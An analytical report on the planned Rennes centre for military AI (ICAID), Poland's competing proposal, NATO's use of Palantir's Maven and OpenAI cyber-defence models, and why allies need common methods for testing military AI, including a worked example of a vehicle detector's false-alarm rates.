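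The practical benefit for Arcadia is smaller, because having a Polish or Swedish officer in Rennes does not make Arcadia's industrial consortium more international. France would have to give foreign companies a real share of the work. There are signs that it may, as La Lettre reported that the French armed forces wanted open competition for Arcadia's contracts and that Thales faced strong rivals, including the Danish company Systematic.

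France also has to avoid using the centre to promote Arcadia. Germany's notes suggest that Berlin would object to a centre whose standards suited one French product. But the notes also help explain why Germany might want to join. If German systems must exchange data with Arcadia anyway, Berlin has an interest in helping to write the common rules, and it can do that in Rennes without buying the French software. ICAID would be most attractive to partners like Germany if it treated Arcadia like any other system under test.

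### The Polish proposal

On 29 June 2026, representatives of the SET Foundation, a Polish think tank on security, energy and technology, met the leadership of the National Security Bureau at the Presidential Palace in Warsaw. They told the bureau's head, Bartosz Grodecki, that NATO's AI centre could and should be in Poland, according to the foundation's communiqué, *Centrum Doskonałości NATO ds. AI* (2026). Fifteen other think tanks and organisations supported the initiative.

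The idea came from Karolina Grenda, a reserve colonel at the foundation. Tomasz Zdzikot, a co-author, chairs the foundation's council and was also deputy chair of a council that advises the Polish president on security and defence, so the proposal had a supporter close to the president from the start.

Their first argument, which Grenda made in wGospodarce's *Centrum Doskonałości NATO ds. AI w Polsce?*, was that NATO lists AI first among the technologies it expects to change the world but had no centre devoted to it. This was a good argument for creating a centre, but it supported the French plan just as well.

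Arguing for Poland, Grenda said that its experts were among the world's best in cybersecurity, computing and the sciences, and that the country had a growing academic base in AI and above-average use of AI in society. She added that Poland had deep operational knowledge from its role on NATO's eastern flank and spent a larger share of its economy on defence than any other ally. Defence24's *Poland will fight for NATO AI* put that spending at 4.3% of GDP in 2025.

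Poland's most distinctive argument was its position on NATO's eastern flank. It borders Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, and its forces deal every day with some of the threats that a military AI system would have to recognise. Officers with this experience could help the centre choose realistic problems and spot tests that were too easy. France could offer more AI engineers but did not have the same experience at its own borders.

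The other claims were weaker. High defence spending shows that a government takes defence seriously, but most of the money goes on things other than AI. Widespread public use of AI does not mean that the armed forces know how to use it. Poland's computing talent is an advantage, but France could make a similar claim and already had a military agency that employed computing specialists.

The supporters also cared about Poland's standing in NATO. wGospodarce noted that Poland leads two accredited centres, one for counter-intelligence in Kraków and one for military police in Bydgoszcz, while Germany and Italy lead three each. France, like Poland, hosts two. Zdzikot thought an allied centre was the most effective way to place Poland among NATO's leaders in new technology.

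After the cyberattacks of 2007, Estonia built up a centre in Tallinn that is now known worldwide, and the Polish group thought Poland could do the same with AI. Estonia's example shows that a state can lead on a subject without a large army or a big technology industry. But in 2026 another candidate, Rennes, was already well ahead.

### What would the Polish centre have done, and where?

The published accounts of the proposal do not name a city. The foundation wanted the centre in Poland and apparently left the choice of site to the government. Rennes had an advantage because France could show its allies an existing cluster there.

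The proposed tasks were also fairly general. The communiqué and wGospodarce listed only the usual work of a Centre of Excellence. Zdzikot said the centre should gather NATO's knowledge of AI in one place. There was no public work programme, list of posts or budget.

Grenda was more specific, telling Olech that the mandate should cover only AI as a technology. Such a centre might, for example, work out how to check any model for errors, and the cyber centre in Tallinn would apply that method to network defence. This would reduce overlap, but the limit might be hard to keep to. Which errors matter depends on how a model is used, so the centre would still need specialists in command, intelligence and other fields.

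### Did the Polish government make a bid?

There is no public sign that the Polish government wanted to host the centre. The foundation and its partners asked Poland to begin diplomatic efforts so that the centre could be established at the NATO summit in Ankara in early July. Experts from the Defence Institute and other specialists also called for a Polish initiative at the summit, according to Defence24. The article's headline, that Poland would "fight" for the centre, overstated the evidence, because the people quoted were making a recommendation to the state.

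The audience at the Presidential Palace could not have submitted a bid by itself. The National Security Bureau advises and assists the president, while the government runs the armed forces' budget and would have had to commit the money, premises and posts. Poland might have made NATO a confidential offer, but La Lettre's reports on the competition for allied support do not mention a Polish rival.

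The timetable was unrealistic in any case. Under the foundation's own plan, Poland would gather interested allies, define the centre's mission and structure, and then present an offer to Allied Command Transformation. Poland could not have completed these steps in about a week, and the summit could at most have produced a statement of support.

Wojciech Dąbrowski, the foundation's president, said he knew about the French initiative but had discussed at the palace why Poland should be the framework nation. Grenda continued to make the case in public, including in an interview with Radio Warszawa, where she called Poland a natural candidate. She does not appear to have persuaded the government to challenge France.

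### Poland's own military AI unit

Poland's military AI body, the Centre for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (CISI in its Polish initials), is newer than AMIAD. It started work in 2025 as part of Poland's cyber forces command. Colonel Piotr Turek leads it, according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko Polskie zbuduje własny system obronny. Odetnie się od zagranicznych sieci* (2026).

CISI builds practical applications for the whole defence ministry. It aims to get working technology into soldiers' daily service, whereas AMIAD also has a research branch. Lieutenant Colonel Przemysław Lipczyński, a CISI officer, described the unit as a hub that combines the resources of the armed forces, science and industry and turns them into interoperable capabilities.

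An important project of the cyber forces is AIRON, a set of AI services for the ministry and the armed forces. It has separate versions for classified and unclassified networks to keep sensitive data on the right system. Spider's Web described a broader Polish effort to develop AI that can analyse thousands of documents, detect cyberattacks and help commanders plan, including where there is no internet connection. The government plans to spend billions of zlotys on it.

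The unit's work fits the Polish defence ministry's AI strategy. The strategy's three operational goals were to prepare the ministry for AI, deploy the technology on a large scale and protect the ministry's strategic resources and solutions. The last goal resembles France's concern with sovereignty, but Poland has chosen a mixed approach, since it also has a deal with Palantir.

CISI would have given a Polish bid some technical support, but in June 2026 it was only about a year old and had plenty of work at home. Running a multinational centre would have taken some of its few experienced people away from AIRON and similar projects. As a member of ICAID, Poland can send a few officers and leave most of the administration to France.

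### Why did Poland decide to join Rennes?

The Polish government does not appear to have given a reason for joining the Rennes centre. The news agency reports in onvista and The Express Tribune relied on the French defence ministry's announcement, which listed Poland among the countries that intended to join but did not explain their motives. It is unclear whether Warsaw had considered hosting the centre. If it had not, the decision to join Rennes went against the think tanks' campaign but did not reverse a government plan.

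The most likely explanation is that a Polish alternative had become impractical. NATO was not taking on new centres, so Poland could no longer offer what the foundation had mainly wanted, an accredited centre in Poland. Poland could have founded one outside NATO, as France did, but it would have needed partners, and obvious candidates such as Germany, Italy and Sweden were joining the centre in Rennes.

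Joining early also gives Poland a say in the centre's design. The members have yet to write the founding texts, so an early member can ask for a narrower mandate or for work on the threats that Poland faces. The members could also use those texts to settle Grenda's concern about overlap with other centres. A country that joined later would probably have to accept what the founders had agreed.

Poland also gave up little with the decision, because a declared intention does not bind it. Membership would not prevent it from buying American software either, so it can work with France on common methods without sharing the French aim of replacing Palantir.

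Poland's declaration is useful to France because the only known campaign for a rival centre took place in Poland. The declaration does not formally rule out a Polish centre. If NATO ends its pause before it recognises ICAID, Poland could still offer to host a centre, though it would be competing with one it had helped to found.

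## What is the Rennes centre meant to do?

The Rennes centre is meant to help its members adopt military AI faster and agree on how to buy, deploy and test it. It will not build AI for the armed forces. It would mainly produce common methods, which could let allies rely on one another's test results instead of each testing the same system. The published plans are general and do not yet include a test method.

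### The announced tasks

The French defence ministry wants the centre to bring together experts from partner countries who design, buy, deploy or evaluate military AI, according to Le Monde Informatique. Its first job is to form an international community of these experts, who would share lessons from operations, spread good practice and try to anticipate changes in the technology.

The lessons from operations may be the most valuable part, because armies often discover a system's weaknesses only when soldiers use it, and they rarely publish what they find. If a Swedish unit noticed that an image-analysis tool worked poorly in snow, it could warn a Polish unit that was about to buy it. In a statement after the November conference, quoted in The Express Tribune, the ministry similarly said it wanted to share feedback so that AI systems would closely meet practical needs.

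The centre would also develop common methods and reference standards for adopting AI, with a focus on reliability. According to Le Monde Informatique, members need to be able to assess how a system behaves, understand its limits and have enough confidence in its results.

The ministry says the aim of all this work is speed, and AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told Euronews the same, EconoTimes reported. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) had already argued that France could not leave its forces out of AI research while allies and hostile states were using the technology to seek an advantage.

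Common tests can speed up adoption, because an army that trusts a partner's results needs to do fewer checks of its own. But a careful test will sometimes show that a system is not ready. If governments judged the centre by how quickly they adopted AI, its staff would have a reason to play down bad results. The founding texts could reduce this risk by letting staff report failures to all members without the host's approval.

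### How does it differ from AMIAD?

AMIAD develops AI and deploys it with the French armed forces. It uses Mistral's technology to draft weapons contracts and plan naval missions, for example, according to the French technology site Numerama, which interviewed the agency's Alain Droniou in October. ICAID might work out how a defence ministry should check a mission planner before officers rely on it, or what rights the ministry should demand from the supplier. It would not produce such tools itself.

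This division makes sense for a small multinational body. A few dozen people could not maintain software for several armies, and members with their own defence industries would probably object if the centre competed with them. The centre is also a more credible judge of products if it makes none itself.

The centre would not be fully independent, however, because AMIAD leads the project and half the staff may be French. If French staff wrote the test for a system that AMIAD had helped to build, partners might reasonably doubt the result. Putting another country's staff in charge of that test would reduce that doubt.

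The announced tasks also don't specify whether the centre will test products itself or only write the methods and let members run the tests. Writing methods mainly takes expertise and negotiation, but running tests also takes computers, realistic data and often access to military equipment. The choice will therefore largely determine how many people the centre needs.

### The November challenge in Rennes

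From 12 to 14 November 2026, eight teams, three of them foreign, took part in a challenge in Rennes. They worked on using staff maps, the detailed maps on which armies plan operations, to improve military logistics. Le Monde Informatique called the event a first concrete illustration of the centre's approach because it applied different technical methods to a real operational problem. The results do not appear to be public.

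The published description does not specify what the teams had to produce, but the subject is clearly useful for planning supply routes. Officers have to know which roads can take heavy lorries, where the bridges are and which other routes they could use if one were destroyed. Maps show much of this as symbols and labels. If an AI system could read them, staff would not have to enter the information by hand, and a planning program could then compare routes.

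Logistics was also a sensible subject for an event with foreign teams. Maps are usually less secret than targeting data, and people can check many of the answers, such as whether a bridge is where the software placed it. Countries also draw their maps differently, so a tool that works on French maps may fail on Polish ones. This is a small example of the interoperability problem that the centre is meant to solve.

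Three days is enough to build prototypes and compare ideas, but not to show that a tool is reliable. To turn the challenge into a common test, the organisers would need maps that no team had seen, an agreed set of correct answers and the same scoring for everyone.

### Why do allies need common tests?

In a multinational operation, one country's forces may act on the output of another country's AI. For example, a French commander might receive a list of vehicles that a Polish system had found in drone images. To use the list sensibly, the commander needs to know how often the system is wrong and under what conditions. The French therefore need to know what the Polish army's tests involved, not just that it tested the system.

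Another problem is that five countries buying the same product may pay for five separate tests, and a small country without its own test facilities may have to rely on the supplier's figures.

European law does not provide a common test. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the law firm CMS explained in *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). The exemption depends on purpose, so the same image-analysis software might come under the Act when border guards use it but not when only the army does. Other laws, including the law of armed conflict and procurement law, still apply to military systems, but they do not set a common way of scoring an image detector.

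The gap matters more when countries develop a system together, because several armies may later have to decide whether it works. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research across the EU and Norway, supported 62 projects from its 2024 round with close to €1 billion, CMS reported, and the European Commission announced another €1.07 billion for 57 projects in April 2026. Some involve AI, including image analysis for intelligence, software agents for cyber defence and a swarm of ten drones. The centre could not use one test for such different systems.

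### A worked example: one detector, two verdicts

In this hypothetical example, a program searches aerial images for vehicles. It raises an alarm on 95% of images with a vehicle and 5% of images without one. Two allies each test it on 10,000 images. Both will accept a system only if at least half of its alarms are correct.

Ally A watches a large, mostly empty area, where 1% of the images contain a vehicle. Ally B watches roads near a front line, where 20% do.

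| | Ally A | Ally B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images with a vehicle | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 1,900 |
| Empty images | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Total alarms | 590 | 2,300 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 83% |
| Share of all images judged correctly | 95% | 95% |

Ally A rejects the program and Ally B accepts it, even though it performed equally well in both tests and neither ally made a mistake. They disagree because Ally A has far more empty images, and each one could cause a false alarm.

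The calculation can be written as a formula. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images with a vehicle, then:

share of alarms that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With these detection and false-alarm rates, exactly half of the alarms are correct when 5% of the images contain a vehicle. The program meets the allies' requirement above that level but not below it. For Ally A to accept the program, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

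The last row of the table shows how a poor measure can hide the problem. The supplier could truthfully tell both allies that its program judged 95% of images correctly, but a useless program that called every image empty would judge 99% of Ally A's images correctly.

The allies could avoid much of the confusion by exchanging the detection and false-alarm rates instead of their verdicts. Ally A could then put Ally B's rates into the formula with its own share of vehicles. This works only if the rates are the same in both places, and terrain, weather and camouflage can change them.

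### What must a common method fix?

A common method would have to start with the test data. The allies need to agree on who decides the correct answers and on what counts as a vehicle, including awkward cases such as a burnt-out lorry or a tank half hidden under trees. The supplier must not have trained the program on the test images, because the program might then score well by having memorised them.

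The data must also contain enough instances of what the program is meant to find. Ally A used 10,000 images in the example, but only the 100 with a vehicle in them can be used to measure how often the program finds one. If it finds 95 of those 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. If it finds the same share of Ally B's 2,000 vehicles, the range narrows to roughly 94% to 96%.

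Operating conditions matter just as much. A summer test in Brittany reveals little about how a system will perform in winter in northern Sweden, and an average score can hide the difference. If one vehicle image in ten were foggy, a program that found 98% of vehicles in clear weather and only 68% in fog would still find 95% overall. The method should therefore require separate results for each important condition. Opponents will also try to make the system fail. CMS listed hacking, spoofing and false data among the risks of military AI, so the testers should include people whose job is to deceive the system.

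The allies then have to choose the measures and the settings. Many detectors give each image a score, and the user sets the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold finds more vehicles but causes more false alarms, so two armies using different thresholds can get very different results from the same product. The right balance depends on the task, since missing an ambush and firing at a civilian lorry are different kinds of mistake. A common method could specify which figures every ally reports and let each one choose its own pass mark.

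Measures are harder to choose for generative AI, which produces text or plans. A naval mission can have several good plans, so there may be no single correct answer to compare the output with. Experienced officers would have to grade the plans against agreed criteria. More than one officer would need to grade each plan to check that the scores did not depend mainly on who gave them.

Tests also have to cover how people use the system. Suppose an analyst in the constructed example needs 30 seconds per image. Checking all 10,000 images would take about 83 hours, while checking Ally A's 590 alarms would take less than five. If Ally A can accept missing five of the 100 vehicles, it might therefore find the program very useful for a first search, even though most of the alarms are wrong. But the program would be dangerous if its alarms went straight onto a list of targets. Analysts can also become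 careless if they see too many false alarms or if the system is usually right. A good test would compare analysts working with and without the program under realistic time pressure.

A product that keeps changing needs repeated testing, because an update can improve the average result and still make the program worse in fog. CMS advised that systems affecting targeting or combat decisions should go through legal review before deployment and again when their functions change materially. The firm also pointed out that procurement law shapes testing obligations, audit rights and control over updates. An army needs those rights in its contract if it wants to inspect a new version before using it. The centre could draft standard clauses and define which changes require a full retest. Some retests should follow a fixed schedule, because performance can also fall without an update when an opponent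 changes its camouflage or vehicles.

Secrecy may be the hardest part to agree on. The most realistic images often come from secret sensors or real operations, and governments may refuse to share them. *AI in Defence*, by Thales, the French defence company and one of Arcadia's developers, proposes ways to work together without sharing such images. Each participant could improve a pre-trained model separately, or several could train one jointly without pooling their sensitive data. Thales also recommends anonymising data, protecting exchanges with cryptography and keeping a full record of how a model was made. The company would benefit commercially if governments found such cooperation easier, but the idea is reasonable.

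Thales's proposals are mainly about training, but allies could test systems in a similar way. Each country would run the agreed procedure on its own secret images and send only the figures to the others. Its partners would have to trust that it had followed the procedure, unless it allowed observers from another member state. Even the figures can be sensitive, because an opponent who learned that a detector fails in fog would know when to move. The centre could publish its methods but would probably have to restrict many of the results.

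### Can tests show whether AI follows NATO's principles?

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, contains six principles of responsible use. The alliance revised the strategy in 2024 to reflect newer developments such as generative AI, as CMS noted. In the revised version, it also called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. ICAID will start outside NATO, but all five declared participants are allies and France wants accreditation later. The principles are therefore an obvious basis for its work, though some are much easier to test than others.

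| Principle | What it requires | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use that comply with national and international law | Error rates and other facts that lawyers need for a review |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Whether records show who approved a decision |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can understand and review to an appropriate degree | Whether reviewers can reconstruct a result, and whether explanations help users notice errors |
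| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life | Error rates in normal conditions, under attack and after updates |
| Governability | Use for the intended functions, with ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | How quickly operators notice a fault and stop the system |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Differences in error rates between places, groups or types of object |

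Reliability is the easiest to measure, though the vehicle detector shows that even this takes careful choices. Bias can also be measured once someone has decided what to compare. For instance, testers could check whether a detector mistakes farm tractors for military vehicles more often in one region than in another, but they would need images from both regions.

Governability depends partly on human performance. Testers can introduce a fault and time how long operators take to notice it and switch the system off. They can also check whether an operator who has to approve a strike gets enough time and information to refuse. Whether that amounts to adequate human control is a political and legal judgement. The European Defence Fund already excludes from funding systems that lack meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike individuals, according to CMS.

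An error rate cannot show by itself that a system is lawful. Allies could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether they may use the system, because they have different national laws and have not all joined the same treaties. Under French principles published by Vie publique, the French government's public information site, the forces' operations and weapons in armed conflict are subject to the humanitarian treaties France has accepted, the French constitution and national law. The United States, for example, is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons.

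A test can confirm that a system records its users' decisions, but it also cannot settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. CMS argued that responsibility has to be assessed across the whole chain, from design and testing to procurement and operational use. That chain could eventually include ICAID. If an army accepted a faulty system because it had passed a test based on the centre's method, investigators would want to know whether the method was adequate. The founding texts should make clear that the decision to use a system remains with each government.

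### Can about 34 people do this?

The announced minimum of 34 staff looks small for such a broad mission. The project's leaders have not publicly explained how they chose that number, and there appears to have been no public debate about whether it is enough.

If a quarter of the staff worked on management, administration and events, about 25 specialists would remain. Dividing them equally among design, buying, deployment and evaluation would leave about six people for each subject. Six people could probably write and maintain a few test methods, but they could not test every important system that five or more armies wanted to buy, especially if each update required another test.

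Testing military AI takes specialists in statistics and software, as well as people who know how soldiers would use the system. Companies compete for the specialists, and military officers usually move on after a few years. A centre of this size could lose much of its knowledge of a subject if two or three people left.

The decision not to build AI services makes the task more manageable. Le Monde Informatique reported that ICAID would complement AMIAD, so it may be able to borrow French engineers or equipment. Members could also run tests in their own laboratories and have the staff in Rennes compare the results.

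The centre would be more likely to succeed if it began with one narrow task, such as detecting vehicles in images or reading maps for logistics. Its staff could write a test method and ask two members to apply it separately to the same product. If the results differed, the staff could find out why and correct the method before moving on to systems that are harder to test.

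## What military AI do the allies already share?

NATO's headquarters share a battlefield AI system made by Palantir, and the alliance's cyber defenders use models from the American company OpenAI. NATO is also planning an AI-supported surveillance network for its eastern flank, and several of its bodies already work on AI policy, research and testing. The allies appear to have no common method for measuring how well such systems work, and they disagree about how much to rely on American ones.

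### Maven, NATO's battlefield software

The Maven Smart System combines information from many sources on one map. It takes in images, video and other data from drones, satellites and sensors, and uses machine learning to detect, classify and track objects on the battlefield, according to *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir’s Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025). In *Czar czy czort*, Świerczyński (2026) described a map on which an officer might see red symbols for approaching enemy forces and even single trees in a border forest. Such a system can also hold data on an army's own troops and supplies and suggest which unit should respond, but it can use only the data that its owners give it.

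NATO's communications agency bought Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to a Financial Times report summarised in hi-tech.ua's *Palantir artificial intelligence system adopted for NATO use*. The system reached full operating capability in June 2026. It runs on the alliance's classified network, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), which summarises a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. NATO uses it to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations, as 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026) reported, citing The Times.

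NATO does not appear to have published a price for its Maven system. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) put it at €480 million, but that figure may mistakenly come from the Pentagon's own Maven contract, which was worth $480 million until the Pentagon raised it to $1.275 billion in May 2025.

NATO's purchase is for its headquarters, and each country decides whether to buy the system for its own army. France and Germany opted out, Fox and Lion reported, and France developed Arcadia instead. France's domestic intelligence service had also recently stopped using Palantir's software, according to Kort.news. The Netherlands, which has used some Palantir products on a small scale since 2010, was still evaluating Maven in July. French and German officers posted to NATO's operational headquarters may therefore work with a system that their own armies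 have chosen not to buy.

Maven's main attraction is its speed. The American military used it widely in the attacks on Iran, which hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told NOS that this speed was worrying. It averages one target every 69 seconds, but that does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many teams work at once and may have prepared some of the targets long before. To find that out, an army would have to record how long its officers take over each decision and how often they reject the software's suggestion.

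### The surveillance network for the eastern flank

In July 2026, the Polish news site PCh24.pl reported on a NATO plan to watch Russian troop movements in real time from Finland to Romania (*NATO wdroży zaawansowany system AI do śledzenia ruchu wojsk na wschodniej flance*, 2026). According to the article, the network would connect sensors in space, in the air, on the water and underwater. AI would analyse the data and try to predict what enemy forces would do next.

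Every NATO member would receive the analysis and the coordinates of targets at the same time. The allies could then quickly work out which of them had the best means of responding, such as long-range artillery, drones or missile defence. The plan also includes a border zone where only uncrewed systems would operate, attacking an invading force before regular units joined the fighting. Major Matt Bluebaugh, a US Army spokesman, said the technology would not replace soldiers, armoured vehicles or aircraft, but would give commanders more time to decide.

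The report relied on United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, and gave no completion date, budget or supplier for the network. It is better evidence of what NATO wants than of what the allies can do today. Drone Edge, a $40 billion initiative that NATO launched at the Ankara summit's industry forum that week, is separate. Members are to invest in defences against drones and expand training over five years. They also promised to have five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027.

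The network would make the common tests planned in Rennes more urgent, because every ally would receive the same data and an error in one country's software could spread to all of them within seconds.

### OpenAI and cyber defence

NATO's work with OpenAI is about protecting computer networks. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to the company's 17 November announcement, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Through a programme called Daybreak, vetted specialists use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm weaknesses and test repairs.

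OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, tokens being the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. That is well beyond a small trial, but the figure is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the period it covered. The raw count probably includes text that the models read again at each step of a long task, and it does not measure how many weaknesses NATO fixed. NCIA is still learning what the models cost and how people use them, according to a statement by its general manager, Dylan Browne, in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026).

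Better evidence of results comes from outside NATO. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the EU institutions' cyber emergency team used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 possible flaws as genuine. That figure does not show how many flaws the models missed, and the review covered only source code, not running applications. In Poland, the national cyber emergency team used OpenAI's models to find six weaknesses in a widely used router system, some of which attackers had already exploited, according to Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026).

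NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has begun to train people for this work. More than 250 specialists from over 40 countries took part in its exercise Crossed Swords from 2 to 6 November. The exercise had a separate track on AI agents for the first time. These are programs that use tools and carry out several steps of a task before reporting to a person. Participants built agents, ran them in a simulated conflict and evaluated the results, using Daybreak and locally run models. The organisers stressed human oversight.

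The accredited centre in Tallinn, which has almost every ally as a member, already does work close to what France plans for Rennes. ICAID, the Rennes centre, could avoid repeating that work by leaving cyber agents to the Tallinn centre and adopting its evaluation methods where they suit other uses. French, German and Polish cyber agencies also have access to OpenAI's models, so at least three of ICAID's five declared participants could bring their own experience.

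### Which NATO bodies already handle AI?

Four NATO bodies have tasks that could overlap with those of the Rennes centre.

| Body | Work on AI | Possible overlap with Rennes |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | National experts turn NATO's principles of responsible use into practical standards | Criteria for a reliable and controllable system |
| Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) | Buys and runs NATO's own systems, including Maven | Lessons from buying and using AI |
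| Science and Technology Organization | Coordinates joint research by scientists from allied countries | Research on test methods |
| Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) | Supports start-ups and connects them with test centres | Running tests |

The review board's mandate is the closest to that of the Rennes centre. Allied defence ministers set up the board in October 2022, and its first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The board could require, for example, that operators be able to stop a system when it behaves unexpectedly, and Rennes could work out how to test whether they can do so in time. If the two bodies worked separately, a company might have to satisfy two different standards.

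ICAID will be small, so it could benefit from the DIANA accelerator's test centres, which NATO's 2024 AI strategy proposed using as part of an alliance-wide testing network. Staff in Rennes could write a test method and ask one of these centres to apply it, saving the cost of their own laboratories. They would have to negotiate access, because ICAID is starting outside NATO and has no automatic claim on the alliance's resources.

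The scientists' network and NCIA overlap less with the plan. The network can study a difficult problem for years, but an army about to buy a product needs an answer within months. NCIA knows a lot about Maven, but mainly as the buyer for NATO's headquarters. None of the four bodies is mainly responsible for gathering what national armies learn from using AI and turning it into common tests. This is the clearest gap for ICAID to fill, if its members are willing to share their failures.

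### The British-German agreement

Some allies are also cooperating in pairs. On 2 November 2026, the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, announced plans for Britain and Germany to test and develop military AI together and gradually introduce it into their forces. He described them in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung before meeting his German counterpart, Boris Pistorius, in Berlin, according to Xinhua's *英德两国拟将人工智能纳入军事合作* (2026), which relied on the German news agency dpa.

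The UK and Germany signed the Trinity House defence agreement in October 2024. The UK government's *UK-Germany Trinity House Agreement on Defence* mentioned joint doctrine for future land warfare, supported by AI. According to the UK government, the two countries added a cyber project a year later that lets their cyber commands share data, intelligence and tools securely with each other and with NATO allies. According to China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026), their ministers' joint statement extends that project to AI, including joint research, testing and use.

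Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments have so far agreed on a direction but have not named any systems or budgets. Officials and companies are due to meet in spring 2027 to shape the plan.

The agreement may help explain why Britain was not among the countries that backed the Rennes centre on 20 November. Britain already had a way to test AI with Germany without waiting for NATO to recognise a new centre. But neither government appears to have linked the two projects, and Germany evidently thought it could take part in both.

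Germany could now be negotiating test methods with Britain and the Rennes group at the same time. If it used the same methods with both, French or Polish officers could use British results even if Britain never joined the centre. If the methods differed, German companies might have to test the same product twice, which is one of the problems ICAID is meant to solve.

### Poland's contract with Palantir

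Poland's defence ministry signed a contract for Maven on 27 November, a week after the country declared that it intended to join the Rennes centre. The contract is worth about $300 million over five years, starting when Poland's cyber forces command puts the system into service (Warsaw Business Journal, *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir*, 2026). Poland will call the software Saturn, and talks on the deal go back to 2023 (Jones, *Poland signs AI deal with ‘controversial’ US tech firm Palantir*, 2026). It plans to use the software in every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, 2026).

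Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called the country's contract with Palantir "a watershed moment" for its forces' operational capabilities, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). He had signed a letter of intent with Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, in October 2025.

According to *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026), the ministry expected concern about foreign control and said that Polish intelligence services had vetted the software and that the data would stay on Polish military infrastructure. It also said that Palantir would have no access to the data and could not shut the system down remotely. The ministry's cyber incident team would log and monitor every operation, and a human commander would always make the final decision on a target.

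These assurances did not satisfy the critics. Piotr Mieczkowski, an industry representative, objected to relying on non-European technology. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that the contract would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives. Before the signing, protesters had demanded public scrutiny and an independent audit. Świerczyński wrote that no military purchase had caused so much distrust in a long time.

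Some of the distrust is about Palantir itself, which supplies software to Israel and to the American immigration enforcement agency. Amnesty International has raised human rights concerns about this work. The company denies links to the Israeli military's AI targeting systems but says it supports Israeli security missions, Polskie Radio reported.

The contract may make Poland a more useful member of ICAID. The cyber forces command that will introduce Maven also contains CISI, the Polish military AI unit. CISI's officers are obvious candidates for posts in Rennes, where they could tell other members how the software performs in a national army. It is not publicly known whether the contract allows Poland to share test results with other governments.

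### Should European allies depend on American systems?

ICDS, the Estonian think tank, wants European allies to be able to use military AI without the United States, partly because American policy has changed. European governments had assumed that American AI-enabled weapons would continue to meet the principles that the allies had agreed. Under the second Trump administration, according to ICDS, Washington has put competition with China first and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. A presidential memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models faster, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has the same aim. European governments put more weight on safety, transparency and accountability.

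Even if Washington never cut off the software and it kept running perfectly, updates written for American priorities could change it in ways that a European army would not accept. The buyer would then have to notice the change and be free to refuse the update.

Fear of a cut-off grew in October 2026, when Kyiv accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military satellite service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk said the American military set the limits, while President Trump said he was not responsible. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, called the disruptions "extremely concerning" but told Reuters that neither his company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion.

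The claim is plausible, because Maven runs on NATO's own network while SpaceX operates the satellites itself. But it comes from the seller, and an outside audit would be stronger evidence. A system can also lose much of its value without being switched off. If Palantir stopped sending updates, security flaws would go unfixed and the detectors would gradually become less reliable as Russia introduced new vehicles and camouflage. The risk is probably greater with the most advanced language models, which companies usually run on their own servers and can withdraw by closing an account.

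The main argument for buying American software is now that it is available sooner. Poland is trying to build its own system, but Świerczyński argued that it could not catch up within a few years with software that Palantir has developed for more than a decade. The Polish army studied Maven for three years and concluded that it was indispensable. No European alternative was ready when NATO's version became fully operational, and Arcadia is not yet in service. Poland also gets software that NATO's headquarters already use, which should make it easier to exchange data with them.

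Poland will pay about $60 million a year, a modest price by military standards, while Arcadia is expected to cost billions of euros to develop. But a country keeps a system it develops itself, whereas a subscription ends when the customer stops paying.

Klicki's objection about the market is harder to answer. Each army that chooses Maven leaves European companies with one fewer customer and less experience from real use, which gives the next army more reason to choose Maven. But a single government cannot solve this by waiting. If Poland had refused to buy, it would have faced the military risk alone, and a European competitor would still have needed several other large customers.

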